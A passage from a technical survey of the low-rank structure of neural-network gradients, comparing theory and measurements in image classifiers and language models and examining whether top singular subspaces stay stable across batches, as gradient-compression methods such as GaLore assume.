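Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove similar growth when the targets come from a second layer of random features, so the trained layer cannot fit them exactly. Both models keep the features fixed, as does the lemma of Zhao and colleagues, so neither result covers a network that learns its features. Davis and Drusvyatskiy also trained a small GPT-style model, and the nuclear rank of its embedding gradient rose from roughly 100 to 400 during training. The embedding weights multiply fixed token indicators, but the rest of the network was learning at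 the same time, so the mechanism in the theory may not have caused the rise.

### From gradients to weights

Low-rank gradients can still produce full-rank weights, because the total change in a weight matrix is the sum of many updates. For example, 32 updates of rank 128 in different subspaces can produce a full-rank change in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. GaLore relies on this when it switches subspaces during training.

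Weight decay links the gradient's rank more directly to the rank of the weight matrix W. Let G now be the ordinary gradient of the loss. Each SGD step subtracts η(G + λW) from W, so training can stop only where G = −λW. There, the full-batch gradient is a multiple of W and has the same exact, stable and nuclear ranks. With weight decay, the loss gradient therefore need not approach rank one, even when the slowest component has rank one.

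Weight decay also makes the weights gradually forget old gradients. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, use this to bound the rank of the weights. Each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − ηλ and then subtracts ηG. Repeating this over the last s steps gives

W_T = (1 − ηλ)ˢ W_{T−s} − η[G_{T−1} + (1 − ηλ)G_{T−2} + … + (1 − ηλ)ˢ⁻¹G_{T−s}].

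Each gradient has rank at most N, so the sum in square brackets has rank at most sN. The first term contains everything older. After s = ln(2/ε)/(ηλ) steps, its factor (1 − ηλ)ˢ is at most about ε/2. If the norm of the weights changes slowly enough, the old weights W_{T−s} are at most twice as large as the current ones. It follows that W_T is within a relative error ε of a matrix of rank at most

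N ln(2/ε)/(ηλ).

Galanti and colleagues define λ differently, so their formula has 2λ where this one has λ. The bound holds for any data, starting weights and network depth. It predicts lower ranks for smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay.

Galanti and colleagues found all three trends in ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They also found that weight decay was necessary for the effect, and that the lower rank made little difference to accuracy on new data. But the bound does not explain the size of the effect. With the learning rates and weight decay in their batch-size experiments, the bound exceeds 11,000 even for a single layer input and any ε below one, while no weight matrix in ResNet-18 can have rank above 512.

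The paper also compares the bound with measured ranks in a fully connected network of width 10,000, trained with batches of six images. At a relative error of 1%, the bound is about 19,900, nearly twice the width. It falls below the width only at relative errors of about 14% or more.

For language models the bound is far weaker still. In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model of width 2,048 on batches of 66,000 tokens, so one batch supplies 32 times as many outer products as the layer has inputs. At common values of the learning rate (0.0003) and weight decay (0.1), it takes about 177,000 steps before the earlier weights can be ignored to within 1%. The bound is then about 12 billion. Language models are also usually trained with AdamW, whose updates can have full rank even when the gradients do not, so the counting argument does not apply directly.

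Weights can lose stable rank for other reasons. Ren and colleagues studied a five-million-parameter language model whose training failed when its gradients grew out of control. The stable rank of its weight matrices dropped sharply before the failure. When they periodically made all the singular values of each weight matrix equal, training remained stable.

To explain the drop, Ren and colleagues analyse a linear layer whose inputs and errors align with the singular directions of its weight matrix W. Each gradient step then changes the singular values of W without rotating its singular directions. If the largest singular value grows by a greater percentage than the others, the stable rank falls. For example, if singular values of 2 and 1 grow to 2.3 and 1.1, the stable rank drops from 1.25 to 1.23. They present this as one possible mechanism under strong assumptions. The gradient in this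 example has full rank, so the stable rank of the weights can fall without low-rank gradients.

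## Measured spectra, from small image networks to large language models

The theory so far allows almost any spectrum. Depending on the data, the layer and the stage of training, a batch gradient may have one dominant direction, several, or a tail that holds most of the energy. Measurements can narrow this down, but we need to interpret them carefully because researchers have measured different matrices, used different batch sizes and defined rank differently.

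### A surprise in small image networks

Yang and colleagues came across low-rank batch gradients while studying how to choose learning rates for wider networks. To their surprise, the stable rank stayed low even at large batch sizes, which their theory did not cover.

Each network had random weights and two hidden layers of 300 units, and mapped a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 numbers) to ten outputs. For each batch size, the researchers drew a random set of images and computed one gradient for the 300 × 300 matrix between the hidden layers. They did this ten times with new weights and images. The gradient's stable rank stayed below 10, out of a possible 300, with both ReLU and tanh activations. The researchers report similar curves for trained networks.

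A stable rank below 10 does not determine how the energy is spread beyond the top direction. At a stable rank of exactly 10, the gradient might have only ten nonzero singular values, all equal, in which case nine directions hold 90% of the energy. Or the top direction might hold a tenth of the energy and the other 299 share the rest equally, in which case it takes 267 directions to reach 90%. The measurement is therefore consistent with both explanations discussed earlier, error vectors confined to nine dimensions and a spike from the mean of ReLU outputs.

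To find the cause, Yang and colleagues collected a batch's layer inputs in one matrix and its error vectors in another, and found that both matrices had low stable ranks. Low stable ranks in these matrices make a low stable rank in the gradient more likely but do not guarantee it. In the earlier two-example calculation with cosines of 0.9 and −0.9, the inputs and the errors each have a stable rank of 1.05, yet the gradient has a stable rank of 2, the highest possible for two examples.

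They also measured how strongly the gradient acts on the inputs in its own batch. For each input h, they divided the length of Gh by the largest singular value of G times the length of h. For a batch of one, this ratio is one. For a vector in a random direction, the ratio's mean square is the stable rank divided by the width, so at a stable rank of 10 and a width of 300 the ratio would typically be about 0.18. The measured average did not fall much as the batch grew, so the inputs must lie partly along the gradient's leading directions. A mean shared by the inputs is enough to cause this. In the earlier model of random ReLU outputs, the ratio would be about 0.56 in large batches, even though the errors in that model are pure noise.

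### The spectrum of a language-model gradient

*Spectra* covers much larger networks, the Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, at several stages of training. The researchers computed the singular values of the gradient in the deepest feedforward layer. They also compared the singular values at the start and end of training for a feedforward matrix in the first layer and for attention key matrices in early and deep layers.

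In every case, the spectrum had a small group of singular values roughly 10 to 100 times larger than the rest, which formed a smooth tail. The group made up about 1.5% of the directions at every model size, which would be about 61 directions in a layer of width 4,096.

This percentage gives the position of a gap in the spectrum, but not the energy on either side of it. That depends heavily on whether the spike is 10 or 100 times as high as the tail. Suppose a gradient has 1,000 directions, of which 15 form a spike of equal singular values and 985 form a flat tail:

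| Spike singular values relative to tail | Energy in the spike | Stable rank | Nuclear rank | Directions for 90% of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 60% | 25 | 518 | 752 |
| 100 times | 99% | 15 | 41 | 14 |

The spike alone holds 90% of the energy only if its singular values are at least 24 times those of the tail. A gradient at the lower end of the reported range therefore has an obvious spike but still needs three quarters of its directions to reach 90% of the energy. Both rows have a stable rank of at most 25, so the stable rank barely reflects this difference.

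The researchers did measure energy for AdamW's momentum, the running average of past gradients. The spike held about 50% of it during pretraining of Qwen3-0.6B. If the tail is flat, the spike is then only about eight times as high as the tail. A single batch gradient may be less concentrated than the momentum, because averaging removes some sampling noise, which makes up a larger share of the small singular directions.

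AdamW's other running average, of the squared gradient entries, was far more concentrated, with 97% of its energy in the spike. This is weak evidence about the gradients, because the entries of this average are all positive, which creates a dominant direction just as the positive outputs of ReLU do. Even if the gradient entries were independent noise of equal variance, the long-run average of their squares would be a matrix whose entries are all equal, which has rank one.

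### Testing the effect of frequent tokens and word order

To find out what produces the spike, the researchers recomputed the gradients of Qwen3-0.6B and LLaMA3-8B in two tests. In the first, they divided the loss at each position by the frequency of its token in the training text, so that common and rare tokens had similar total weight. In the second, they kept the ordinary loss but shuffled the tokens within each sentence.

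As described earlier, reweighting lowered the largest singular value by more than 25%, while shuffling raised the leading ones. Unless the drop was much larger than 25%, a good part of the leading direction does not depend on unequal token frequencies. This assumes the original and reweighted losses have a similar overall scale, since dividing by frequencies can also enlarge or shrink the whole gradient.

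The tail hardly changed in either test. *Spectra* interprets this as evidence that the spike reflects common grammatical patterns and the tail reflects finer, context-dependent meaning. The evidence for the claim about the tail is weak, because the comparison uses absolute changes in the singular values. If every singular value fell by 25%, one of size 100 would drop by 25 and one of size 1 by only 0.25, so the tail would look unaffected on a plot of absolute changes.

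The tests also compare singular values but not singular directions. Shuffled text may raise the largest singular value by adding a large new component in a direction that matters little for ordinary text. The shuffling test shows that large errors on disordered text produce a large spike, but not that the spike in ordinary training encodes word order.

### How much energy a chosen subspace captures

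Methods that compress gradients keep a fixed number of directions, so they depend on how much of the gradient those directions capture. In *Geometrically Principled Randomized Optimization for Efficient LLM Training*, Rajabi, Nonta and Rambhatla (2025) measured this while training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on C4, a collection of web text. They trained the model, which has a width of 2,048, for 10,000 steps with a batch size of 32, adding up gradients over two accumulation steps before each weight update.

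They projected each layer's gradient onto a subspace of 256, 512 or 1,024 dimensions and divided the norm of the result by the norm of the full gradient. At rank 512, the ratio began above 50% in all seven layer types and then fell quickly early in training. Deeper layers generally had lower values. The ratio settled at about 40–50% at rank 256 and about 70–80% at rank 1,024. The second feedforward matrix was an exception to the general decline.

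Rajabi and colleagues call this ratio a fraction of the gradient's energy, but it is a ratio of norms and must be squared to give that fraction. The ratio of 70–80% at rank 1,024 corresponds to 49–64% of the energy, so the discarded part holds 36–51%, rather than the 20–30% they state.

Two reference values help in judging these numbers. A random subspace of r dimensions captures on average r/2,048 of the energy of any gradient in this layer. A subspace fitted to the gradient captures more, even if the gradient is pure noise, because some singular values of a random matrix are larger than others. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix of independent Gaussian entries, random-matrix theory gives the values in the last column:

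| Dimensions kept | Energy in a random subspace | Energy measured by Rajabi and colleagues | Energy in the best subspace for pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12.5% | 16–25% | 38% |
| 512 | 25% | Above 25% at the start | 62% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 49–64% | 89% |

The measured shares are close to what a random subspace would hold and well below what the best subspace would hold for pure noise. For the wider feedforward matrices (2,048 × 5,461), the best 1,024 directions of pure noise would hold about 75%, more than the measured share. If the subspaces were the leading singular directions of the gradients they were tested on, those gradients would have to be spread more evenly across directions than noise. This is very unlikely, since minibatch gradients contain noise.

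A better explanation is that the subspaces did not match the current gradients. Rajabi and colleagues do not specify how they chose the subspaces for this measurement, but their training methods update a subspace only once every 100 steps. One of these methods starts with the leading directions of the first gradient and then moves the subspace at random. That alone would make the captured share start high and fall towards the value for a random subspace. The decline during training may therefore have little to do with the rank of the gradients. The measurements still give a lower limit on the energy that the best subspace of the same size would capture.

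Rajabi and colleagues draw a different conclusion, that almost any subspace captures the gradient about equally well. They base it on the derivative of the approximation error with respect to the subspace, which was small in nearly all layers. If the columns of S are perpendicular, have length one and span the subspace, this derivative is

−2(I − SSᵀ)GGᵀS.

A small derivative is not evidence of an even spectrum. The derivative is zero whenever the subspace is spanned by any of the singular directions of G. This includes the best subspace for a strongly concentrated gradient, where other subspaces would do much worse. The derivative is also proportional to the square of the gradient's size, so making the gradient ten times smaller makes the derivative a hundred times smaller without changing the rank.

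### Single attention heads during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a simple task can produce much stronger concentration. In *Gradient-Free Optimization for Matrix functions*, Allen, Cherry and colleagues (2026) study how to train without backpropagation. They estimate the gradient from how fast the loss changes along a limited number of directions. This takes fewer measurements if the gradient is close to low rank, so they first check whether it is.

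They fine-tuned OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, for a single SGD step on 32 examples from SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head has its own query, key and value matrices. In this model, these matrices are 2,560 × 80, and there are 1,024 heads in total.

For 83% of the heads, a rank-four matrix matched the query gradient with a relative error of at most 5%. The same was true of the key gradient in 59% of heads and the value gradient in 58%. This error is a ratio of norms, so its square is the fraction of energy lost, and the four directions hold at least 99.75% of the energy. In GPT-2, an older and smaller model with 144 heads, a rank-two matrix met the same error limit for 85% of the query gradients, 86% of the key gradients and 77% of the value gradients.

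These results are for single heads, whose gradients cannot have a rank above 80. The 32 heads in a layer together form a 2,560 × 2,560 query matrix. If each head's gradient has rank four, the gradient of the full matrix can have any rank from 4 to 128, depending on how much the heads' gradients overlap. Even 128 is only 5% of the width, so the full gradient would still be low rank.

The task probably contributes to the concentration. Like the paraphrase task in the previous section, SST-2 has only two answers, which limits how the output errors can vary. The batch is also small and consists of single sentences. If the pretrained model already classifies most of them correctly, a few difficult examples may supply most of the gradient. Allen and colleagues cite a similar finding by Chen and colleagues (2025) for one attention head of OPT-1.3B, also during fine-tuning. Pretraining uses far more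 tokens per batch and has tens of thousands of possible answers at each position, so these results are a poor guide to it.

### The gradient of a language model's outputs

The number of possible answers directly affects the error vectors at the output layer. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured the matrix of these errors, which they call the logit gradient. It has one row for each context (a position in the text together with the tokens before it) and one column for each token in the vocabulary. It is a gradient with respect to the network's outputs, not its weights, and is the transpose of the output layer's matrix Δ in the batch formula.

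Its exact rank grows with the variety of tokens in the batch. Each row contains the model's predicted probabilities, minus one in the column of the token that actually came next. Godey and Artzi prove that the rank is high by an argument that, in simplified form, has these steps:

1. Choose k positions with k different next tokens, where k is smaller than the vocabulary, and keep only the columns for these tokens. This leaves a k × k matrix.
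2. Arrange the rows so that the entries for the correct tokens are on the diagonal. The diagonal entries are then negative, and all the others are positive.
3. Each complete row adds up to zero. The omitted columns contained only positive numbers, so what remains of each row has a negative sum.
4. Each diagonal entry is therefore larger in size than the rest of its row combined. A matrix with this property always has full rank, so the rank of the logit gradient is at least k.

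For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and gives each a probability of 0.2. Three positions with different next tokens produce a 3 × 3 matrix with −0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere. In each row, the diagonal entry has a magnitude of 0.8, which is larger than the sum of the other two entries, 0.4, so the rank is three. As a batch grows to include most of the vocabulary, the rank approaches its upper limit of one less than the vocabulary size.

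Godey and Artzi confirmed this growth in Pythia, a family of open language models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They counted the entries above 0.000001 on the diagonal of a QR decomposition, which takes less computation than a singular value decomposition. The count rose rapidly with the batch size and approached the size of the vocabulary.

The singular values of the same matrix were far from equal. Godey and Artzi report that in Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 directions accounted for 70% of the logit gradient's total norm, but reaching 99.9% took up to 30,000 directions at the largest batch size of 500,000 tokens. If they mean the norm itself rather than its square, the 1,000 directions hold about 49% of the energy and the 30,000 hold 99.8%.

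Word frequency may explain some of this concentration. If a model gives all tokens nearly equal probabilities, the logit gradient is close to a matrix with −1 for each correct token and zeros elsewhere. As with the token vectors discussed earlier, its squared singular values are roughly the token counts. The share of the energy in the 1,000 leading directions would therefore be about the same as the share of the text made up of the 1,000 most common tokens. The match would be looser for a trained model, which makes smaller errors on predictable tokens.

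A high-rank logit gradient can still produce weight gradients of much lower rank. Pythia-1B has a width of 2,048, so the gradient of its output weights has rank at most 2,048, even when the logit gradient has a rank near 50,000. The output weights also reduce each error vector from about 50,000 numbers to 2,048 before it reaches earlier layers.

Most of the logit gradient's energy (its squared norm) is lost when it passes back through the output weights. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, the part that cannot pass through had 95–99% of the norm of the whole gradient. Since the two parts are perpendicular, their energies add up to the total, so 2–10% of the energy gets through. Godey and Artzi also report a cosine of 0.1 to 0.3 between the surviving part and the original gradient. This is essentially the same result, because the cosine equals the square root of the surviving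 energy fraction. That square root is 0.14 when the lost part has 99% of the norm and 0.31 when it has 95%.

By comparison, a random 2,048-dimensional subspace of the logits would keep about 4% of the energy. If the output weights preserved the 1,000 leading directions of the logit gradient, about half of its energy would remain. The weights evidently don't preserve them, so we can infer little about the rank of gradients deeper in the network from the concentration at the output.

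### Gradient vectors across training steps

All the measurements above describe single matrices. Gur-Ari and colleagues found a link between whole-network gradients and the Hessian's directions of strongest curvature, which is the best-known evidence for the shared-subspace claim.

An appendix to *Gradient Descent for Low-Rank Functions* explains how curvature and later gradients are connected. Near a point θ₀ in the space of all weights, the gradient of the loss at another point θ is approximately

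(gradient at θ₀) + (Hessian at θ₀) × (θ − θ₀).

Suppose the Hessian at θ₀ has r − 1 strong directions, and its curvature in every other direction is at most κ. Then all nearby gradients lie close to the r-dimensional space spanned by the strong directions and the gradient at θ₀. At distance d from θ₀, the part of the gradient outside this space has norm at most κd plus a term proportional to d².

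This guarantee can stop being useful after a few steps. If the gradient's length stays roughly constant, t steps with learning rate η move the weights by at most about ηt times that length. If we ignore the d² term, the relative error may be as large as ηtκ. With η = 0.01 and κ = 1, this bound reaches 10% after ten steps. The gradients may stay near the subspace for longer, but a low-rank Hessian does not ensure that they will.

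The same paper includes a small experiment on the MNIST digits. The researchers trained a network with 784 hidden ReLU units and 623,290 weights until it classified over 98% of test images correctly. They then made 100 copies, added random noise to every weight in each copy, and computed each copy's gradient on the same 200 test images. The gradients formed a 623,290 × 100 matrix, and ten singular directions, as many as there are digit classes, held most of its energy.

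The 100 gradients come from noisy copies of the trained network, not from successive training steps. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 per weight, which puts each copy a distance of about 158 from the trained network in weight space. By comparison, the vector of all initial weights has a length of about 28 under the default settings of Keras, the software that the researchers used. The experiment therefore compares networks with largely random weights. All 100 gradients were also computed on the same images, which excludes the sampling noise that makes gradients vary from one training step to the next.

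The experiment illustrates how different the two claims are. The 100 gradient vectors lay mostly in a ten-dimensional space, but each vector contains a 784 × 784 hidden-layer gradient computed from 200 images. The rank of that matrix can be as high as 200.

A shared subspace can also exist within one layer. *Spectra* compares the leading right singular directions of consecutive gradients, which lie in the space of layer inputs, and reports a similarity above 0.98 throughout training. This similarity is the largest canonical correlation, the cosine of the smallest angle between the two subspaces. It reaches its maximum of 1 if the subspaces share a single direction, however much their other directions differ. The mean of the layer inputs changes little from one step to the next and could supply such a direction by itself.

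A subspace can be stable without being where learning happens. Song and colleagues removed the dominant high-curvature part of each SGD step, and their small networks trained just as well.

### Comparing the measurements

| Study | Matrix | Batch | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Hidden layer of an image classifier, 300 × 300 | Varied, to well above the layer width | Stable rank | Below 10 |
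| *Spectra* | Feedforward and attention matrices, Qwen3 0.6B–32B | Not given with the spectra | Position and size of the gap after the spike | 1.5% of directions, 10–100 times the tail |
| Rajabi and colleagues | Seven types of layer, 1B Llama | 32, with two accumulation steps | Share of norm in a chosen subspace | 40–50% at rank 256, 70–80% at rank 1,024 |
| Allen and colleagues | Single attention heads, OPT-2.7B, 2,560 × 80 | 32 examples | Share of heads with at most 5% error at rank four | 58–83% |
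| Godey and Artzi | Outputs, not weights, Pythia-1B | Up to 500,000 tokens | Directions needed for a share of the norm | Under 1,000 for 70%, up to 30,000 for 99.9% |
| *Gradient Descent for Low-Rank Functions* | 100 whole-network gradients, MNIST | 200 images | Energy of the stacked gradients | Mostly in ten directions |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. For the same batch, the logit gradient of Pythia-1B can have a rank near 50,000 by exact count, 30,000 at a threshold of 99.9%, and under 1,000 at 70%. The results for small image networks and for Qwen3 may also come from similar spectra, because a single large singular value above a long tail gives a low stable rank and appears as a spike in a plot of the singular values.

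OPT-2.7B and the 1B Llama model still differ widely after conversion to energy. In most OPT heads, four directions, or 5% of the maximum, hold at least 99.75% of the energy. In the Llama model, 1,024 directions, or half of the maximum, hold 49–64%. The OPT measurements come from fine-tuning on a task with two answers and use the best subspace for each gradient, while the Llama measurements come from pretraining and use subspaces that fit the gradients poorly.

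The Qwen3 and Llama results also conflict when taken at face value. A spike ten times as high as a flat tail would put 60% of the energy in 1.5% of the directions, but the Llama subspaces captured at most 25% of the energy with 12.5% of the directions. The mismatch between subspace and gradient could also explain this conflict. Computing the full singular value decomposition of the Llama gradients would resolve the question by giving the energy in the best 256 directions at each step.

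## Resampling experiments: which gradient directions survive a change of batch

The gradient from one batch is the gradient over all the data at the current weights (the signal) plus sampling noise that depends on which examples are in the batch. The noise has its own singular values and leading directions, and it can even have a spike, as in the earlier calculation with random ReLU outputs. We therefore can't tell from the spectrum of a single batch gradient which of its leading directions another batch would reproduce.

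Splitting the batch can. Suppose two halves, with no examples in common, give the gradients G_A = S + E_A and G_B = S + E_B at the same weights. The signal S is the same in both, while the noise terms E_A and E_B are independent. Any agreement between the leading directions of the two halves then comes from the signal or from chance. The difference between the halves isolates the noise:

(G_A − G_B)/2 = (E_A − E_B)/2.

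Chaitanya, Zhou and Gionis (2026) point out in *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* that this difference has the same covariance as the noise in the average of the two halves.

### Two halves of one batch

Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, used this idea to test an assumption behind GaLore and similar methods. These methods compute the top-r subspace of a gradient, keep it for some number of steps and then compute a new one. This makes most sense if the subspace is a stable property of the gradient and changes slowly.

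To compare two r-dimensional subspaces, Thomas uses their principal angles. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one available among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. The distance is

√(2r − 2(cos θ₁ + cos θ₂ + … + cos θ_r)).

It is zero if the subspaces coincide and reaches its maximum, √(2r), if they are perpendicular. At r = 128 the maximum is 16.

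The main experiment used a trained Pythia-160M with its weights held fixed. Each gradient came from eight text sequences of 512 tokens. For the embedding matrix and three matrices in the first block, Thomas compared the top 128 directions from separate minibatches. The distance between them averaged 0.725 of the maximum. In a separate measurement, the subspace moved by 0.742 of the maximum over a full refresh interval of training. Most of the apparent movement during training would therefore occur even if the weights did not change.

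The comparison would be cleaner if both numbers came from the same model state and batch size. Thomas repeated the split at five points in the training of Pythia-160M, and the distance rose from 0.648 after 1,000 steps to 0.710 after 143,000. The gap to 0.742 therefore shrank from about 0.09 to about 0.03. Thomas describes the gap as at most a few per cent throughout, which is too low for the early checkpoints. Sampling noise still accounts for most of the distance at every point.

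### What chance alone would give

Random subspaces overlap to some extent, so the benchmark for unrelated subspaces should be lower than the maximum distance. According to random-matrix theory, two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the width of Pythia-160M, are separated by about 0.80 of the maximum. The value of 0.725 is therefore closer to chance than it may seem.

The same benchmark raises doubts about another of Thomas's results. He reports that the subspace moved by 96.7–99.6% of the maximum at each refresh while Pythia-1B was training, for ranks from 32 to 256. At rank 128 the figure was 96.7%, but unrelated subspaces in a model of that width, 2,048, would average about 89%. Successive subspaces would therefore have to overlap less than unrelated ones do, which is implausible for gradients that share a spike. The figures may come from matching singular vectors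 one by one, which gives larger distances, although Thomas states that he used principal angles.

Thomas also reports the reproducible rank, defined as cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ_r. For Pythia-160M it averages about 39 out of 128, with 48 for the query-key-value matrix, 43 for the feedforward matrix, 34 for the embedding and 31 for the attention output. The reproducible rank is a sum of partial overlaps, although Thomas calls it a count of reproducible directions. It would be 39 either if 39 directions agreed perfectly and the rest were perpendicular, or if all 128 principal angles were about 56°.

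Chance also contributes to the reproducible rank. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) proves that for two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is r/d. The reproducible rank expected from chance alone is therefore r²/d, or 21 for Pythia-160M.

A simple model can correct for this. Suppose k₀ directions are identical in both subspaces and the others are random within the remaining d − k₀ dimensions. The expected reproducible rank is then

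k₀ + (r − k₀)²/(d − k₀).

Setting this equal to 39 gives k₀ ≈ 25, so about 25 truly shared directions would explain the result. For the four matrices, in the order above, the corrected values are 37, 30, 18 and 14. Thomas also estimated the number of shared directions from the shape of each spectrum and a calibrated noise level, and got 42, 37, 19 and 17. These estimates are much closer to the corrected values than to the original ones for the embedding and the attention output, and about halfway between for the other two matrices.

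### Other models and the trend with size

Thomas ran the same test on eleven trained models, with four sequences per gradient instead of eight. The table adds the chance level and the corrected number k₀, taking d as each model's width.

| Model | Distance, share of maximum | Reproducible rank (of 128) | Chance level | Shared directions k₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.67 | 50 | 32 | 30 |
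| Pythia-160M | 0.73 | 38 | 21 | 23 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.76 | 33 | 16 | 22 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.81 | 25 | 8 | 19 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.80 | 25 | 8 | 19 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.80 | 25 | 6 | 20 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 21 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.71 | 43 | 13 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.78 | 29 | 8 | 24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 25 | 4 | 22 |
| ViT-B (images) | 0.53 | 76 | 21 | 71 |

About 20 directions are reproducible at this batch size in most of the language models, whatever their width. This describes the results better than Thomas's conclusion that the subspace becomes less reproducible as models grow. Within the Pythia family, the reproducible rank falls from 50 to 21, but much of this decline arises because random subspaces overlap less in a wider space. After correcting for this overlap, the rank falls only from 30 to 18 and hardly changes above one billion parameters.

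The effect is much weaker in ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images. Its corrected number is 71 of the 128 directions. This may be because an image classifier's errors vary in fewer directions than a language model's.

### Why the directions change

Thomas's explanation is that the spectrum has no gap at rank 128. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, the 128th singular value is only about 0.5% larger than the 129th, and no neighbouring values in the smooth part of the spectrum differ by more than about 3%. Small disturbances can easily rotate directions with such similar singular values.

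A 2 × 2 matrix shows how this works. Let the diagonal entries be 1.005 and 1, and let noise put a small number ε in both other positions. Without noise, the leading singular direction is the first coordinate axis. With noise, it turns by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2ε/(1.005 − 1).

If ε = 0.0025, then tan 2θ = 1 and θ = 22.5°. If the other half of the batch has ε = −0.0025, its leading direction turns 22.5° the other way, so the two leading directions are 45° apart, although the noise is only 0.25% of the singular values. If the diagonal entries are 2 and 1, the same noise separates the leading directions by only 0.3°.

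The Davis–Kahan theorem, and Wedin's version for singular vectors, extend this to larger matrices. In a common form, the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces is at most the spectral norm of the noise divided by the gap between the subspace's eigenvalues (or singular values) and the others. When the gap is smaller than the noise norm, this bound exceeds 1 and doesn't limit how far the subspace can rotate.

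But a small gap at rank 128 cannot by itself explain why about 100 directions fail to reproduce. If directions 128 and 129 swap places, only one of the 128 principal angles becomes large, and swaps among the first 128 directions leave the subspace unchanged. To replace most of the subspace, the noise must mix directions whose ranks are far apart. If each singular value were 0.5% larger than the next, the 64th would be about 38% larger than the 128th. The noise must therefore be comparable in size to the tail's singular values, not just to the gaps between adjacent ones.

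*Spectra* found a similarity above 0.98 between consecutive gradients. This is compatible with Thomas's result, because the similarity depends only on the smallest principal angle, whereas Thomas's distance adds up all 128 angles.

### What happens when gradients are averaged

To test whether the tail was pure sampling noise, Thomas averaged N minibatch gradients in each half, with N from 1 to 64. If it were, its singular values should shrink as N^(−1/2), and multiplying them by √N should give a constant. In all four matrices, the product instead grew by a factor of 2.0 to 3.2 between N = 1 and N = 64, which means the singular values shrank at roughly N^(−1/4).

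Thomas interprets the slower decline as evidence that the tail contains real signal, with singular values that follow a power law. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a tail singular value combines a signal of size 1 with noise of size 4, and their energies add. The combined value falls from √17 ≈ 4.1 for one gradient to √1.25 ≈ 1.1 for an average of 64. After multiplication by √N, this value grows by a factor of 2.2, which is within the measured range. The signal's share of the energy rises from 6% to 80%. In this model, the N^(−1/4) rate is temporary, because the singular value levels off once the noise is small.

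Tokens in the same document are related, so they are not independent samples, and this could also slow the decline. Thomas shuffled the documents to break up these relations. The growth factor fell from 2.0–3.2 to 1.7–2.2, so most of the effect remained, but perhaps a third or more came from related text.

The test has another weakness, which the shuffling does not address. The N^(−1/2) rule applies to the total size of independent noise, but not necessarily to each singular value. Suppose the gradients are unrelated rank-one matrices with no signal. The second singular value of one gradient is zero, but an average of 64 gradients has 64 nonzero singular values, so the second singular value grows with N even after multiplication by √N. Real minibatch gradients are less extreme, but if a few tokens dominate each one, the smaller singular values will still grow after this scaling. Reversing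 the sign of half the gradients before averaging would cancel the signal and leave the noise, showing how much of the growth noise can produce.

Thomas fitted the power law to a different part of the spectrum, ranks 3 to 60 of the averaged gradients, and found that the k-th singular value was roughly proportional to k^(−α), with α between 1.03 and 1.35. If this pattern continues to rank 128, neighbouring singular values there differ by about 1%.

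### How much averaging would be enough

Averaging 64 gradients reduced the distance between the halves by only 24–29%, in models with 160 million, 410 million, one billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Thomas concludes that no amount of averaging makes the top-128 subspace well defined, which is a stronger claim than the measurements support.

First, overlap increased more than the modest fall in distance suggests. For Pythia-160M, the distance fell to about 0.55 of the maximum, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.70. This implies a reproducible rank between 60 and 90, depending on how the angles vary, compared with 39 for single gradients. The same calculation for Pythia-2.8B gives roughly 60 to 85, up from about 25.

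Second, a subspace can be stable even when the gap is small, as long as the noise is small compared with the gap. Averaging reduces the noise without changing the gap in the full-data gradient, so enough data will eventually determine the subspace unless the two singular values at the cutoff are equal. Suppose the 128th signal direction is 0.8% stronger than the next and the noise in one gradient is as strong as that direction. Reducing the noise to the size of the gap takes about (1/0.008)² ≈ 16,000 gradients, or 64 million tokens at 4,096 tokens per gradient. That is impractical at every refresh, but most of the 128 directions would become stable with much less data.

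The largest average in the experiment used 262,144 tokens per half, while pretraining batches often contain millions. The reproducible rank of 39 is for gradients from 4,096 tokens, so the rank for a full pretraining batch could be much higher. Thomas does not offer a formula for how the overlap grows. A standard random-matrix model predicted the overlap with an average error of 0.073, more than twice the 0.03 limit he had set in advance for success.

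Momentum also averages gradients, but over successive steps. In *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 500 minibatch gradients from a small GPT-style model with fixed weights. With a momentum coefficient of 0.95, the running average reduces noise energy by a factor of 39, as much as a plain average of 39 gradients. As the coefficient increased, the trailing singular values shrank more than the leading ones, and the subspaces of the top one, five and ten directions moved closer to those of the mean gradient.

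They found the same trend during training, as the weights changed. That test is less convincing because the reference was the mean of the latest 50 gradients and the momentum came from the same 50, so part of the agreement was automatic. Thomas's halves avoid this overlap because they share no examples. The two studies are still compatible, since ten directions lie within the reproducible part of the gradient and 128 extend well beyond it.

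### A real tail that one batch cannot resolve

*Spectra* measured the gradient noise along each direction without estimating the directions from small batches. It averaged gradients over a batch of 1,024 in Qwen3-0.6B and used the singular directions uₖ and vₖ of this reference gradient as fixed axes. For each smaller batch with gradient Gᵢ, it computed uₖᵀGᵢvₖ, the strength of the gradient along the k-th direction. The relative variance is the variance of this number across batches divided by σₖ², the squared singular value of the reference.

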